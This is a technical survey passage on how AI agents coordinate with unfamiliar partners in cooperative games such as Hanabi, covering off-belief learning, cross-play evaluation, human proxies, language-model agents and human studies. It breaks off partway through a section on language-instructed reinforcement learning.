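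Let $h$ be the history of the game as one player has seen it, and $g$ a complete history that includes the hidden cards. The value of that player's position is then

$$U(h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\, U_1(g)$$

where $P(g \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the estimate from step 2, and $U_1(g)$ is the average future score when everyone follows $\pi_1$ from $g$ onwards. The past thus belongs to one policy and the future to another.

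Hu and colleagues prove that a given base policy $\pi_0$ leads to only one $\pi_1$, provided that the agent chooses moves at random with probabilities that rise smoothly with their value. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, $\pi_0$ determines the player's estimate of the hidden cards, which determines the value of each option and so the probability of choosing it. Those probabilities determine the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Equally good moves get equal probabilities, so chance events in training don't determine which one the agent favors. In principle, two laboratories working independently from the same base policy would arrive at the same agent.

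With a random base policy, a red hint means that the card is red and almost nothing more, since a random player doesn't choose hints for a reason. The hint can still reveal a little about the rest of the hand, because a hint has to match at least one card and so the available hints depend slightly on the hand. Hu and colleagues call this kind of play grounded. The agent can still choose moves to inform its partner, as long as the information is in the facts those moves reveal.

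Researchers illustrated this problem with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so he can see the pet. She can also earn 1 point by ending the game, and Bob can earn half a point by declining to guess. Self-play agents learned to use the light, but "on" meant cat in some training runs and dog in others. When the researchers mixed agents from ten runs, the pairs gained 10 points in about half the cases and lost 10 in the rest.

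The off-belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner. Bob interprets the light as if a random Alice had switched it on, so the odds stay even and he would rather take half a point than guess. For Alice, turning on the light is therefore worth half a point, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $10-5=5$. Hu and colleagues also tried an older method, which trains an agent to respond as well as possible to a partner that plays at random. That agent ended the game, because there is no use in spending points to inform a partner who will then act at random. Off-belief learning avoids this by assuming that only past moves were random.

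To let agents read more into each other's moves, the designers repeat the process with the level-1 policy as the new base. Suppose that, going by the facts alone, a red card has a 40% chance of being playable. Suppose also that a level-1 agent would give the red hint 60% of the time if the card were playable and 20% of the time if it were not. A level-2 agent that receives this hint puts the chance at

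$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.2}\approx 0.67$$

When a player points out a card, it becomes worth the risk of playing, because players tend to point out useful cards. A newcomer could work out that reason. Each further level of reasoning builds on the one before it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people usually reason only a few levels deep, and fewer when they think their partner is inexperienced. Agents trained through self-play have no such limit, so their signals can depend on a long chain of assumptions about what the partner expects.

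Level-1 agents averaged 20.92 out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, so literal information is enough for a good score in Hanabi. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played.

People rely far less on literal information. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often the cards players chose should have failed, given only the hints and the visible cards, and subtracted how often they did fail. The gap was 26.2 percentage points in 425 games between people on a public website. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from that information alone would have failed 15.6% of the time, but the card people played failed only 5.3% of the time. The website's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players probably have a smaller gap.

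Among off-belief agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. In a follow-up, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), level-1 agents from separate runs had a gap of 1.2 points when they played together. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a gap need not come from a convention, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces one. But the size of the human gap means that an agent can also fail people by being strictly literal. Such an agent sends hints that anyone can read but misses much of what experienced people mean by their own hints.

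The proof that off-belief learning produces a unique policy covers only games in which players take turns, so it does not apply directly to Overcooked, the other common test game, where both cooks move at every step. If two players choose between two levers once, at the same moment, they have no past moves to interpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can get round this by treating one player as moving first and hiding that move from the other, but the order they choose may change the result. In the pet game, the policies learned at higher levels diverged between runs, because small errors at one level grew at the next. An off-belief learning policy also stays fixed during play, whereas people adapt to each other and make up conventions as they go.

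### Learning the conventions a group already has

Other-Play and off-belief learning look for policies that strangers could arrive at separately. An alternative is to find out what the strangers already do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied an agent that trains in simulation and then joins a group with settled habits. They gave it a few examples of how the group behaves and added a term to the training loss:

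$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}^{PG}_i - \lambda \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a\mid s)$$

The first term penalizes low reward. The second penalizes the policy for giving low probability to the move $a$ that a member of the group made in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the examples count. (The published formula has a plus sign, but the loss has to fall when the agent matches the examples.)

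In one test, ten agents drove around a grid, gaining a point for each destination and losing five for each collision with another agent. Over 20 runs of self-play, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent did badly when moved to a group that drove on the other side. Twenty observed moves, two from each driver, were enough to guide training to the side a group used, though far too few to teach an agent to drive by imitation alone. Self-play taught the agent to drive, so the observed moves only had to show it which side to use.

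Some conventions take more evidence to learn. In a second test, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are $20\times19\times18 = 6{,}840$ possible codes. Speakers and listeners from separate self-play runs could not understand each other, but a fairly small number of examples again fixed this. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, which only had to match symbols to landmarks, but not for the listener, which also had to navigate there.

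A third test used a hunting game in which two agents earn five points each if they reach a stag together, but can collect one-point plants alone. No self-play run produced stag hunters, because an agent gains nothing by hunting until its partner hunts too. Training often did produce them when it included a moderate number of examples from a partner that hunted. So self-play can miss a group's convention even when it is better for everyone, and running self-play many times may not help.

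All the groups in these tests were made up of trained agents, and the method assumes that a group's habits are stable and compatible. A group of people may have several habits at once. Still, the results narrow down what goes wrong when an outsider joins. The self-play driver was competent but lacked one bit of information. Such an agent is much easier to repair than one that cannot drive, provided someone can observe the group first.

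*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that separates behaviour the rules of a task require from behaviour that partners have merely settled on. Its network has one module for the task and another for each partner, and multiplies the two modules' probabilities for each move. During training, an extra penalty pulls the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the partners. Where the rules leave only one good move, this average is concentrated on that move and a new partner changes nothing. Where several moves are equally good, the average is spread among them, and the agent has to learn which one the new partner uses. To do this, it keeps the task module and trains a new partner module. In tests with artificial partners on small tasks, including a version of Hanabi with only one colour,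 this generally worked better than the alternatives tried.

Another experiment tested whether people carry conventions from one task to the next. In 23 pairs, the partners sat in separate rooms and each chose one of four options, scoring a point if they both picked the same good one. They played three versions of the problem five times each, and saw each other's choice after every try. In one version only one option was good, and most pairs found it at once. The other versions had two equally good options, and pairs did less well on their first try. The pairs then moved to new problems, where they did much better on the first try if the same two options were still good than if the good options had changed.

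People can therefore learn an arbitrary convention within a few tries and keep using it, at least when there are only two possible conventions and they can see what their partner did. The fact that an agent's code is arbitrary does not fully explain why a person never learns it.

### Arbitrary codes, changing meanings and lack of time

A person may fail to follow an agent because they can't guess a signal's meaning from the signal itself, as when red means "play your newest card". But such a code may be short enough to write on a slip of paper, and a person who has read it can use it.

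The "hat-guessing" strategies that Cox and colleagues published for five-player Hanabi in 2015 are an extreme case. They are named after puzzles in which people deduce the colour of their own hat from what others say. In one strategy, each hand is assigned a number from 0 to 7, which stands for a recommendation to play or discard one of its four cards. The player giving the hint adds up the numbers for the other four hands and divides by eight, and the remainder determines which of eight kinds of hint to give. If the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 3, they add up to 17 and the remainder is 1. The player whose number is 5 can see that the other three add up to 12, and that only a 5 would leave a remainder of 1. The other three players work out their numbers the same way, so one hint gives all four a recommendation.

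The hint's meaning may have nothing to do with the cards it points out, though to an outsider it appears to be about them. Ordinary reasoning about red cards would not reveal the meaning, but once someone has explained the rule, anybody who can add and divide by eight can follow it. IC would also miss the strategy almost entirely. The next player's reply depends on the hint combined with the other three hands. If the recommendations for those hands are evenly spread and independent of the reply, every reply is equally likely after every kind of hint. Pooled over many games, the IC between hint and reply would then be zero, even though everyone had understood perfectly.

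A code can also be hard to follow because its signals change meaning with the situation. Hu and colleagues say in *Off-Belief Learning* that in self-play the meaning of each action in each situation can vary unpredictably from one training run to another. A player could hardly use such a policy even if someone wrote it out in full. Bard and colleagues consider it impractical for people to memorize nuanced policies or to expect others to do so. Explaining the hat-guessing code helps because one short rule covers every situation, but an explanation that is a long list of exceptions helps much less.

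A person may also fail to follow the code because they have not had enough time to learn it. If each of ten possible hints has a different meaning in the early, middle and late parts of a game, there are 30 meanings to learn. A player who receives a dozen hints per game would see at most 24 of them in two games, but might learn the code in a week of practice. An experiment with short sessions cannot show whether people are unable to learn the code or need more time, unless the experimenters also let some participants practise or explain the code to them.

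IC tends to be higher for a fixed code than for one whose meanings change with the situation. The changing code is probably harder for people to learn, so agents with high IC may be easier for them to follow after some practice.

### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a person can follow what a robot is doing, using the example of an arm reaching for one of two side-by-side objects. The arm's motion is predictable if someone who already knows the target would expect it, which usually means a direct reach. It is legible if someone who does not know the target can infer it early on. These two properties can conflict. An arm that swings wide to one side makes its target obvious sooner, but an observer who knew the target would not have expected the detour.

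Legibility concerns the probability an observer assigns to a goal after seeing the motion, $P(\text{goal}\mid\text{motion})$, and predictability concerns the probability they assign to a motion when they know the goal, $P(\text{motion}\mid\text{goal})$. Both depend on what the observer expects of the robot, so the same motion can be legible to an engineer and baffling to a visitor. IC does not take an observer's expectations into account.

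A Hanabi hint is legible if its recipient can tell what the agent wants done, and predictable if someone who already knew this would have expected that hint. Hu and colleagues describe an Other-Play agent whose hints seem to have been legible but not predictable. It named a colour either to tell its partner to keep a card or to prepare for a number hint that would make the message clear. They say that experienced players do not usually hint this way, but that it is easy to understand. They base this judgement partly on playing with the agent themselves, and people who had not built it might have found its hints harder to understand.

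An agent that discards its oldest card whenever it has no better move is easy to predict after a few turns, even for someone who has no idea what its hints mean. A player in the 2025 experiment by Siu and his colleagues could therefore reasonably give very different answers to the questions about the agent's intentions and its predictability, though both answers count towards the same teamwork rating.

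## Experiments with artificial partners only

If self-play settles on arbitrary codes, agents from separate training runs should play well with their own copies but badly with each other. Researchers can test this without human participants.

### The cross-play matrix

The usual method is to train several agents separately, pair each with every other, and enter the average scores in a table called a cross-play matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $X_{ij}=V(\pi_i,\pi_j)$, the average score when agent $i$ teams up with agent $j$, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores. With $m$ agents, the self-play and cross-play averages are

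$$\mathrm{SP}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}X_{ii}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{XP}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}X_{ij}$$

A high self-play (SP) score and a low cross-play (XP) score mean that the agents have learned the game but play it poorly with each other. Ten agents make 45 mixed pairs, and a computer can easily run a thousand games with each pair and score them without human judgement.

The full matrix contains more information than the averages. Suppose that two drivers keep left, two keep right, and a pair scores 1 if both keep to the same side. Only two of the six pairs of different drivers match, so XP is 0.33, but the matrix also shows that every driver has one compatible partner. A single bad agent can lower the average a lot. If nine agents score 20 with one another and a tenth scores 0 with all of them, XP is 16, but it is 20 without the tenth agent.

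A low score for a pair of policies shows that they do not work well together, but not which player misread the other or whether a person could have learned to read either of them.

### Early results in Hanabi

Bard and colleagues published a cross-play matrix for Hanabi in 2019, showing how agents scored with different partners. It covered the ten best agents from 50 separate runs of ACHA, a learning method that adjusts the probability of each move directly, and one agent trained with Rainbow, which estimates how good each move is and picks the best. Each agent averaged 20 or more with copies of itself. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored essentially zero with every other agent.

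The researchers also found that one ACHA agent had learned to use colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Neither agent could discover the other's code, because their policies made no use of earlier games with a new partner.

Separate Rainbow runs, by contrast, learned almost identical strategies. They mostly hinted numbers, usually to indicate that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that Rainbow had few strategies to choose from because its memory covered only the last move. They also suggest that the runs effectively started learning from the same point, since early random play lost almost every game. Rainbow agents could therefore do well in cross-play with each other simply because they shared a habit, which would not help them play with an ACHA agent.

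Pairing ACHA with SmartBot, the rule-based agent that people later preferred in the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, went even worse. SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules assume nobody will make. After some simple fixes, the pair scored zero.

These averages count a game as zero if the pair loses all its bombs. Bard and colleagues say this rule may matter little in self-play but has a considerable effect when partners are unfamiliar.

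Hu and Foerster introduced the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) in 2019. Agents in training sometimes make random moves to explore, and a partner cannot tell these from deliberate ones, which makes every move less informative. SAD solves this by also showing the partner the move the agent would have made without exploring. The agents can then learn to infer a great deal from each other's moves. After training, they stop making random moves and no longer need the extra information.

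Hu and colleagues compared SAD with two modified versions of it in their 2020 paper on Other-Play, the method that scrambles colours during training. The cross-play averages below leave out the worst agent of each kind.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 |

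SAD averaged 2.5 in cross-play when every agent was included. The three methods score almost the same in self-play, so self-play scores did not predict the failure in cross-play.

The auxiliary task is a prediction exercise that runs alongside ordinary training. For each card in its own hand, the agent has to estimate whether the card is playable, safe to discard, or neither. The agent cannot see the card, but the training program can, and it penalizes wrong estimates. In outline, the loss becomes

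$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}-\lambda\sum_{k}\log q(c_k\mid h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $c_k$ is the true status of card $k$, $q(c_k\mid h)$ is the probability the agent gave to that status after history $h$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the exercise counts.

The exercise probably helped because its right answers are the same in every run. It trains each network to treat a hint as evidence about the cards in its hand. This makes a code in which hints point out playable cards easier to learn than one in which a red hint happens to mean "discard your fourth card". Many codes earn about 24 points in self-play, so the exercise could change which code a run found without changing its score. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

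Results with the auxiliary task also suggest that joint training does not always make agents unreadable. Agents trained with the task still learned only through self-play, but they scored 18 points more than plain SAD agents when paired with agents from separate training runs. A modest change to joint training can therefore lead agents from separate runs to develop compatible codes.

Compatibility is harder with three players. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in three-player self-play but 17.36 when all three came from different training runs. They were less compatible with Clone Bot, an agent trained to imitate human games, averaging 12.18.

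### Partners made by other algorithms

Cross-play between runs of one algorithm mainly tests whether its results are repeatable. Pairing agents trained with different algorithms is a stricter test. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) also distinguishes the two tests, and Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, made the stricter one their main criterion. They found that agents trained with Other-Play or off-belief learning, which do well with partners trained with the same algorithm, do worse in a mixed pool.

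Lucas and Allen's remedy was to train one player to vary its style and the other to handle the variation. At the start of each training game, the program draws a random label and shows it only to the first player. A separate network predicts the label from the play, and training adds a bonus for play that makes the label easy to predict. The first player learns a recognizably different style for each label, and the second learns to play well without access to the label. Lucas and Allen added this method to SAD and reported better results in the mixed pool.

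The bonus rewards any difference that a network can detect, so the styles it produces need not resemble those of people. This may partly explain why Any-Play, despite this training and its success with a varied pool of machines, was one of the two agents with high IC that people rated poorly in 2025.

Two versions of the same algorithm may differ if different programmers write them. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether cross-play between runs of one program is a fair substitute for cross-play between separately written programs. They found no meaningful difference, but they tested only one algorithm, Other-Play, in one game, the cooperative card game Yokai.

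### Human proxies

Testing with a human proxy comes closer to play with people, without the cost of recruiting them. In the most thorough attempt in Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games played on hanab.live.

They first trained networks to predict a person's next move from everything that player had seen so far. These clones copied people well in familiar positions but often fell apart elsewhere. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with their own copies, and the three-player clones in 66% and 76%. The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the original:

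$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}\!\left[\pi_{\mathrm{clone}}\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}\right]$$

The first term rewards a high score, and the second keeps the proxy's moves close to the clone's. Afterwards, each of the four proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves.

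To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues tested them on human games that the clones had not trained on. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, which was 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time. Proxies and people also gave hints about equally often and knew about as much about the cards they played. The proxies played well with the original clones in most games, but some games failed completely.

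The researchers released 3,079 of the human games for others to train on and kept the proxies on their own server. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies. The table gives the two-player results.

| Agent | Mean score with proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 |
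| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the players' conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0 |

The best-response agent trained with a model that imitates human play, and the fictitious co-play agent trained with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. Off-belief learning beat both without using any human games. Other-Play's median score is five points above its mean, probably because many games went well while others scored zero. A person who played with such an agent twice might form a very good or a very bad opinion of it.

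DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 that had no special training in Hanabi. Its average two-player score nearly doubled when it was given a description of the players' conventions, though at least half of its games still scored zero. It played only 100 games, and its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A second part of the challenge measures how well each agent's choices predict human moves. The clone trained on the released games predicted them best of all the entrants but played worst with the humanlike proxies. The best response to a clone played well with the proxies but predicted human moves very badly. An agent can evidently be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

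When the researchers trained a best response with a clone of the full collection instead of the released games, the best response averaged 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored among themselves. It may have done so well partly because the clone and the proxies came from the same data.

Dizdarević and colleagues leave games between the proxies and real people to future work. The players that the proxies imitate follow a published set of conventions, so casual players may respond differently. With proxies, researchers also cannot collect players' reports of being confused or wanting another partner.

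### Which conventions people and agents share

A proxy could match people on every average and still miss conventions that are important but rare. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* offers a way to look for these. The researchers grouped plays by circumstances, such as the partner's last move and the hints the card had already received. For each group, they calculated the convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than the literal information predicts. They did this for the 425 human games and for five levels of off-belief agents. To avoid mistaking noise for patterns, they defined the groups on one half of the games and measured the gaps on the other.

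People and agents shared the most common signal, in which a partner names a card's colour and the player tends to play that card at once. For level-5 agents, these plays were expected to fail 41.1% of the time but failed only 0.8%, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. The gap for people was 40.9 points. An immediate reply to the last hint is the kind of response IC is meant to detect, so people share at least one such response with agents that never trained on human games.

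People and the agents differed most over hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Players on the website learn a convention called the finesse, in which one player hints at a card and the partner responds by playing a different one, whose position in the hand the convention fixes in advance. In 193 human plays of an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card, the chance of failure based on the hints' literal meaning was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. Level-5 agents hardly ever made such plays. In this case, the agent misreads a signal that people share.

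To test whether people were simply reasoning more steps ahead, the researchers tried to reproduce the human results as a mixture of the five agent levels, with one number setting the average depth. The best estimate of that number was the highest allowed in all 2,000 resamples of the data, and the mixture still explained only 10% of the weighted variation. People scored higher than every agent level in 16 of 20 situations. Adding a fixed bonus of 14.3 percentage points for those 16 raised the explained variation to 58%, but part of the improvement results from the researchers choosing those situations because people scored higher there.

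On shared conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so depth of reasoning alone does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that off-belief agents may be unable to represent a hint about one card as a message about another. They also point out that people may not be reasoning very deeply during play, since they can learn the finesse from a guide.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the convention survived, and the agents mostly played the same cards later. IC would miss these delayed replies. Forbidding the agents to play cards known only by colour lowered the score much more, by 5.77 points.

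Agents that read a lot into hints can also do badly with a literal partner. When a level-5 agent played with a level-1 agent, 13.3% of the level-5 agent's plays right after a colour hint failed, compared with about 1% in self-play. The pair averaged 19.33, below the 21.09 that level-1 agents score with copies of themselves. A beginner who hints a colour just to share a fact might mislead a level-5 agent in the same way, but the researchers did not test this with people.

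A clone trained on 1,700 of the released human games kept the common colour-hint convention but lost the human advantage on hints that point elsewhere. After a colour hint of that kind, its gap was −5.7 percentage points, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone was too weak to play with itself, so it played with a level-5 agent. That agent seldom takes part in finesses, so the clone may have had few real ones to respond to. The proxies built by Dizdarević and colleagues learned from far more games and then practised through self-play, but nobody has checked them for these rarer conventions.

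### Partners who can change convention

People do not always stick to one convention, and may follow a partner who proposes a better one. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained agents for partners like this. They took self-play agents that each followed a single convention and used the cross-play matrix to group those that scored similarly with the same partners. They then trained partners that could adapt to some of these conventions but not all. The final agent trained with both fixed and adaptable partners, so it had a reason to find out whether a partner would switch to a better convention before settling for the partner's current one.

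The tests used three small tasks: choosing matching actions over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and sharing the work of building an object. The method helped most when some conventions were worth more than others and the partner could adapt. When every convention in the matching task had a different value, the method's normalized score with adaptable partners was 52.6, compared with 48.1 for the best alternative and 24.0 for fictitious co-play. With fixed partners it scored 36.6, slightly below fictitious co-play's 37.4.

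Sriraman and colleagues put their agent's performance loss with fixed partners at 0–5%. In one version of the building task, however, the agent scored 74.3, about 9% below the best alternative's 81.3. In the matching task, the loss came from experimenting. When the partner was committed to the least valuable convention, the agent tried other actions for three to six rounds before adopting it, while most alternatives took one to three.

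A person might take these trial moves for mistakes, or might recognize what the agent is trying to do and go along with it. The experiments cannot show which would happen because every partner was artificial. The tasks also have only a handful of conventions and do not depend on private signals about hidden cards, so they test how partners agree on a plan more than whether one can understand the other's signals.

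### Language-model agents

Language models have learned from human writing and can use the words in a game's description to guess what a new partner will do. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested them on nine small games. "Text agents" read the situation and choose one move at a time, while "code agents" write a program in advance that covers both players. Both kinds were instructed to aim for a high score with independently made partners.

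One game was the pet game from the work on off-belief learning, in which Alice can signal with a light or pay 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Text agents from different developers averaged well below the 5 points they could have secured by paying. In one instance, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, turned the light on to mean "cat", although it had noted in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean "dog" and described this as the natural convention. Both explanations are easy to follow, but Bob could not tell from the light alone which meaning Alice intended.

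The models were not reliably consistent with themselves either. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it paid to show the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so its partner could not tell from the light which animal it was.

Code agents seemed more likely to rely on arbitrary rules. Each program contains both players' strategies, so an arbitrary assumption in one half always matches the other half, and the program does well in self-play. When half of one program is paired with half of another, their assumptions may not match. Many programs in the pet game relied on an ordering. Some paired "cat", the first animal alphabetically, with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German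 word for dog comes before the word for cat.

In a game where players had to use the meaning of a hint to guess a card, text agents matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies. Code agents sorted the cards or relied on their positions, and did poorly. In one tiny version of Hanabi, however, the code agents all happened to choose the same arbitrary alphabetical rule and scored almost perfectly. Hayler and colleagues caution that the two kinds of agent faced different tests, so their view that code agents are more brittle is a qualitative judgement.

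More capable models did not always coordinate better. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe solution to the pet game, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but made some smaller models show it less often.

The researchers also tried giving every agent the same short instruction to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equally good one. Failures became less common in six of the nine games for text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for those using GPT-5.2. The instruction helped code agents in only two games. It also made agents choose the safe option too often in games where partners had to form a convention as they played. No one has tested whether the instruction makes these agents easier for people to work with, since the study included no new games with human partners.

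## People playing card and hint games with trained agents

In their 2020 paper on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues made the first comparison of how well trained Hanabi agents play with people. They recruited 20 board game club members who knew the game but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent, and knew nothing about either. Participants averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

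Before it played with people, the self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with its own copy and 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same program, a drop of only three points. With people, it scored almost fifteen points lower than with its own copy. Its success with separately trained agents therefore did not carry over to people, who probably lacked habits that those agents shared.

People lost all three bombs in 85% of their games with the self-play agent and 45% of their games with Other-Play, but they kept the points they had scored. Under the published rules, these games would have scored zero, leaving only three of the 20 games with the self-play agent to count. Its average could then have been at most 3.75, and Other-Play's at most 13.75.

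Some decks are much harder than others, so the researchers gave each deck to two people, one playing with each agent. Other-Play got the higher score on 15 decks, tied on two and got the lower score on three. If neither agent had an advantage, each of the 18 untied decks would be a coin toss, and the chance of at least 15 wins would be

$$\frac{\binom{18}{15}+\binom{18}{16}+\binom{18}{17}+\binom{18}{18}}{2^{18}}=\frac{988}{262{,}144}\approx 0.004$$

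Siu and colleagues later wrote that this test used only two decks, but the 2020 paper reports 20 comparisons, with two players for each deck. A more serious limit is that each person played only one game with each agent. The result clearly ranks the two agents but cannot show how people would have done with practice. The researchers also did not report whether the players understood their partners.

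Hand-written agents had already done about as well. Siu and colleagues cite two, by Eger and colleagues (2017) and Liang and colleagues (2019), that averaged about 15 points in experiments with hundreds of people. Both applied the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which describe how listeners infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The players and conditions differed too much to rank the agents, but the trained agents had no obvious advantage over the hand-written ones.

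### Other-Play against SmartBot

In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play than with the rule-based SmartBot, and to prefer Other-Play. Other-Play had the best published cross-play results. SmartBot, written by Arthur O'Dwyer, had the highest self-play score of any rule-based agent, 23.0, but was not designed for unfamiliar partners.

The 29 participants played from home over a video call. After a practice game, each played three games in a row with each of the two unnamed agents. The researchers varied which agent came first. After every game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a scale from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

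Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), though 29 players are too few to establish that the agents were equally good. Scores rose from the first set of three games to the second (p = 0.009), and there was weaker evidence that they rose within each set (p = 0.061). Siu and colleagues attribute both rises to learning. Players had a new partner in the second set, so the rise between sets probably came more from practice with Hanabi and the interface than from learning one agent's habits.

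The participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it more reliable, a better player and a better judge of the game. They were split only on mental workload. Judging by their comments, this may be because some had stopped trying to work with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and no longer saw the point of trying. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people who rated themselves as experts gave up more often, and one participant said the stress gave them a headache.

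After each game, neither the agent nor the player's experience made a significant difference to ratings of the statement about trust, so players showed greater trust in SmartBot only when they compared the two agents directly. The difference between the agents depended on experience for five other statements, about teamwork, comfort, how well the team was playing, and whether the player and the agent understood each other's intentions. The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the other ten did on all five, and by more than a standard deviation on four. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The test seems to have counted all 87 Other-Play games as independent, although each player contributed three, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are.

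Siu and colleagues explain the experts' dislike using Gary Klein's model of expert decision-making, in which experienced people recognize a familiar type of situation and act on it without working everything out. Experts lose this advantage when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know, while novices have less of it to lose. The researchers add that human players commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards, unlike the partners Other-Play assumes.

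The ratings fit this explanation, but the scores add little support for it. Experience correlated with score at 0.25 in SmartBot games and 0.19 in Other-Play games. Only the SmartBot correlation was significant, which Siu and colleagues count as support. But the two values are far too close to show that experience helped more with one agent than with the other.

Experts may also have been better at recognizing bad moves. Lincoln Laboratory reported that one participant felt Other-Play knew the rules but gave bad hints and made bad plays. However, the experts reported understanding Other-Play's intentions less well than the novices did, which favours the researchers' explanation. A player who has lost patience may still give lower ratings on everything.

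The claim about instantaneous coordination (IC) concerns responses that people cannot follow, but the player who complained about ignored hints saw no response at all. An agent may respond closely to hints from a copy of itself, which gives it a high IC in self-play, but do nothing useful with a hint from a person who uses a different convention. That person then finds the agent unresponsive.

Siu and colleagues mention Other-Play agents that use colour hints to mean "discard the fifth card" as an example of a convention that people could not read without long observation. In the 2020 paper, these hints meant "play the fifth card". The agent that used them this way was trained without the auxiliary task, unlike the Other-Play agents that people played with in both experiments. The example is therefore not evidence of what the 29 participants encountered.

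The experiment compared only two agents, so it cannot show that people dislike learned agents in general. Other-Play and SmartBot differ in their conventions, typical mistakes and origins, and any of these could explain the preference. Most participants also considered themselves experienced, and the researchers did not control which decks participants received. They did not measure IC either, but they proposed adding measures of signalling and listening in future work. In their larger 2025 study, the final score again only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent.

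### Telling people the convention

If people struggle because they do not know an agent's conventions, explaining the conventions should help. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) tested this with ten people.

They started from two strategies that experienced players use. In one, a colour hint means "play this card" and a number hint means "keep this card". In the other, the two kinds of hint swap roles. Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction in plain English for each strategy. They gave it to the language model GPT-3.5 along with a description of the partner's last move, and asked whether the agent should make each possible reply. The answers, yes or no, became a rough probability $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ for each move. During training the agent then chose

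$$a=\arg\max_{a}\big[\,Q(h,a)+\lambda\log p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a\mid h)\,\big]$$

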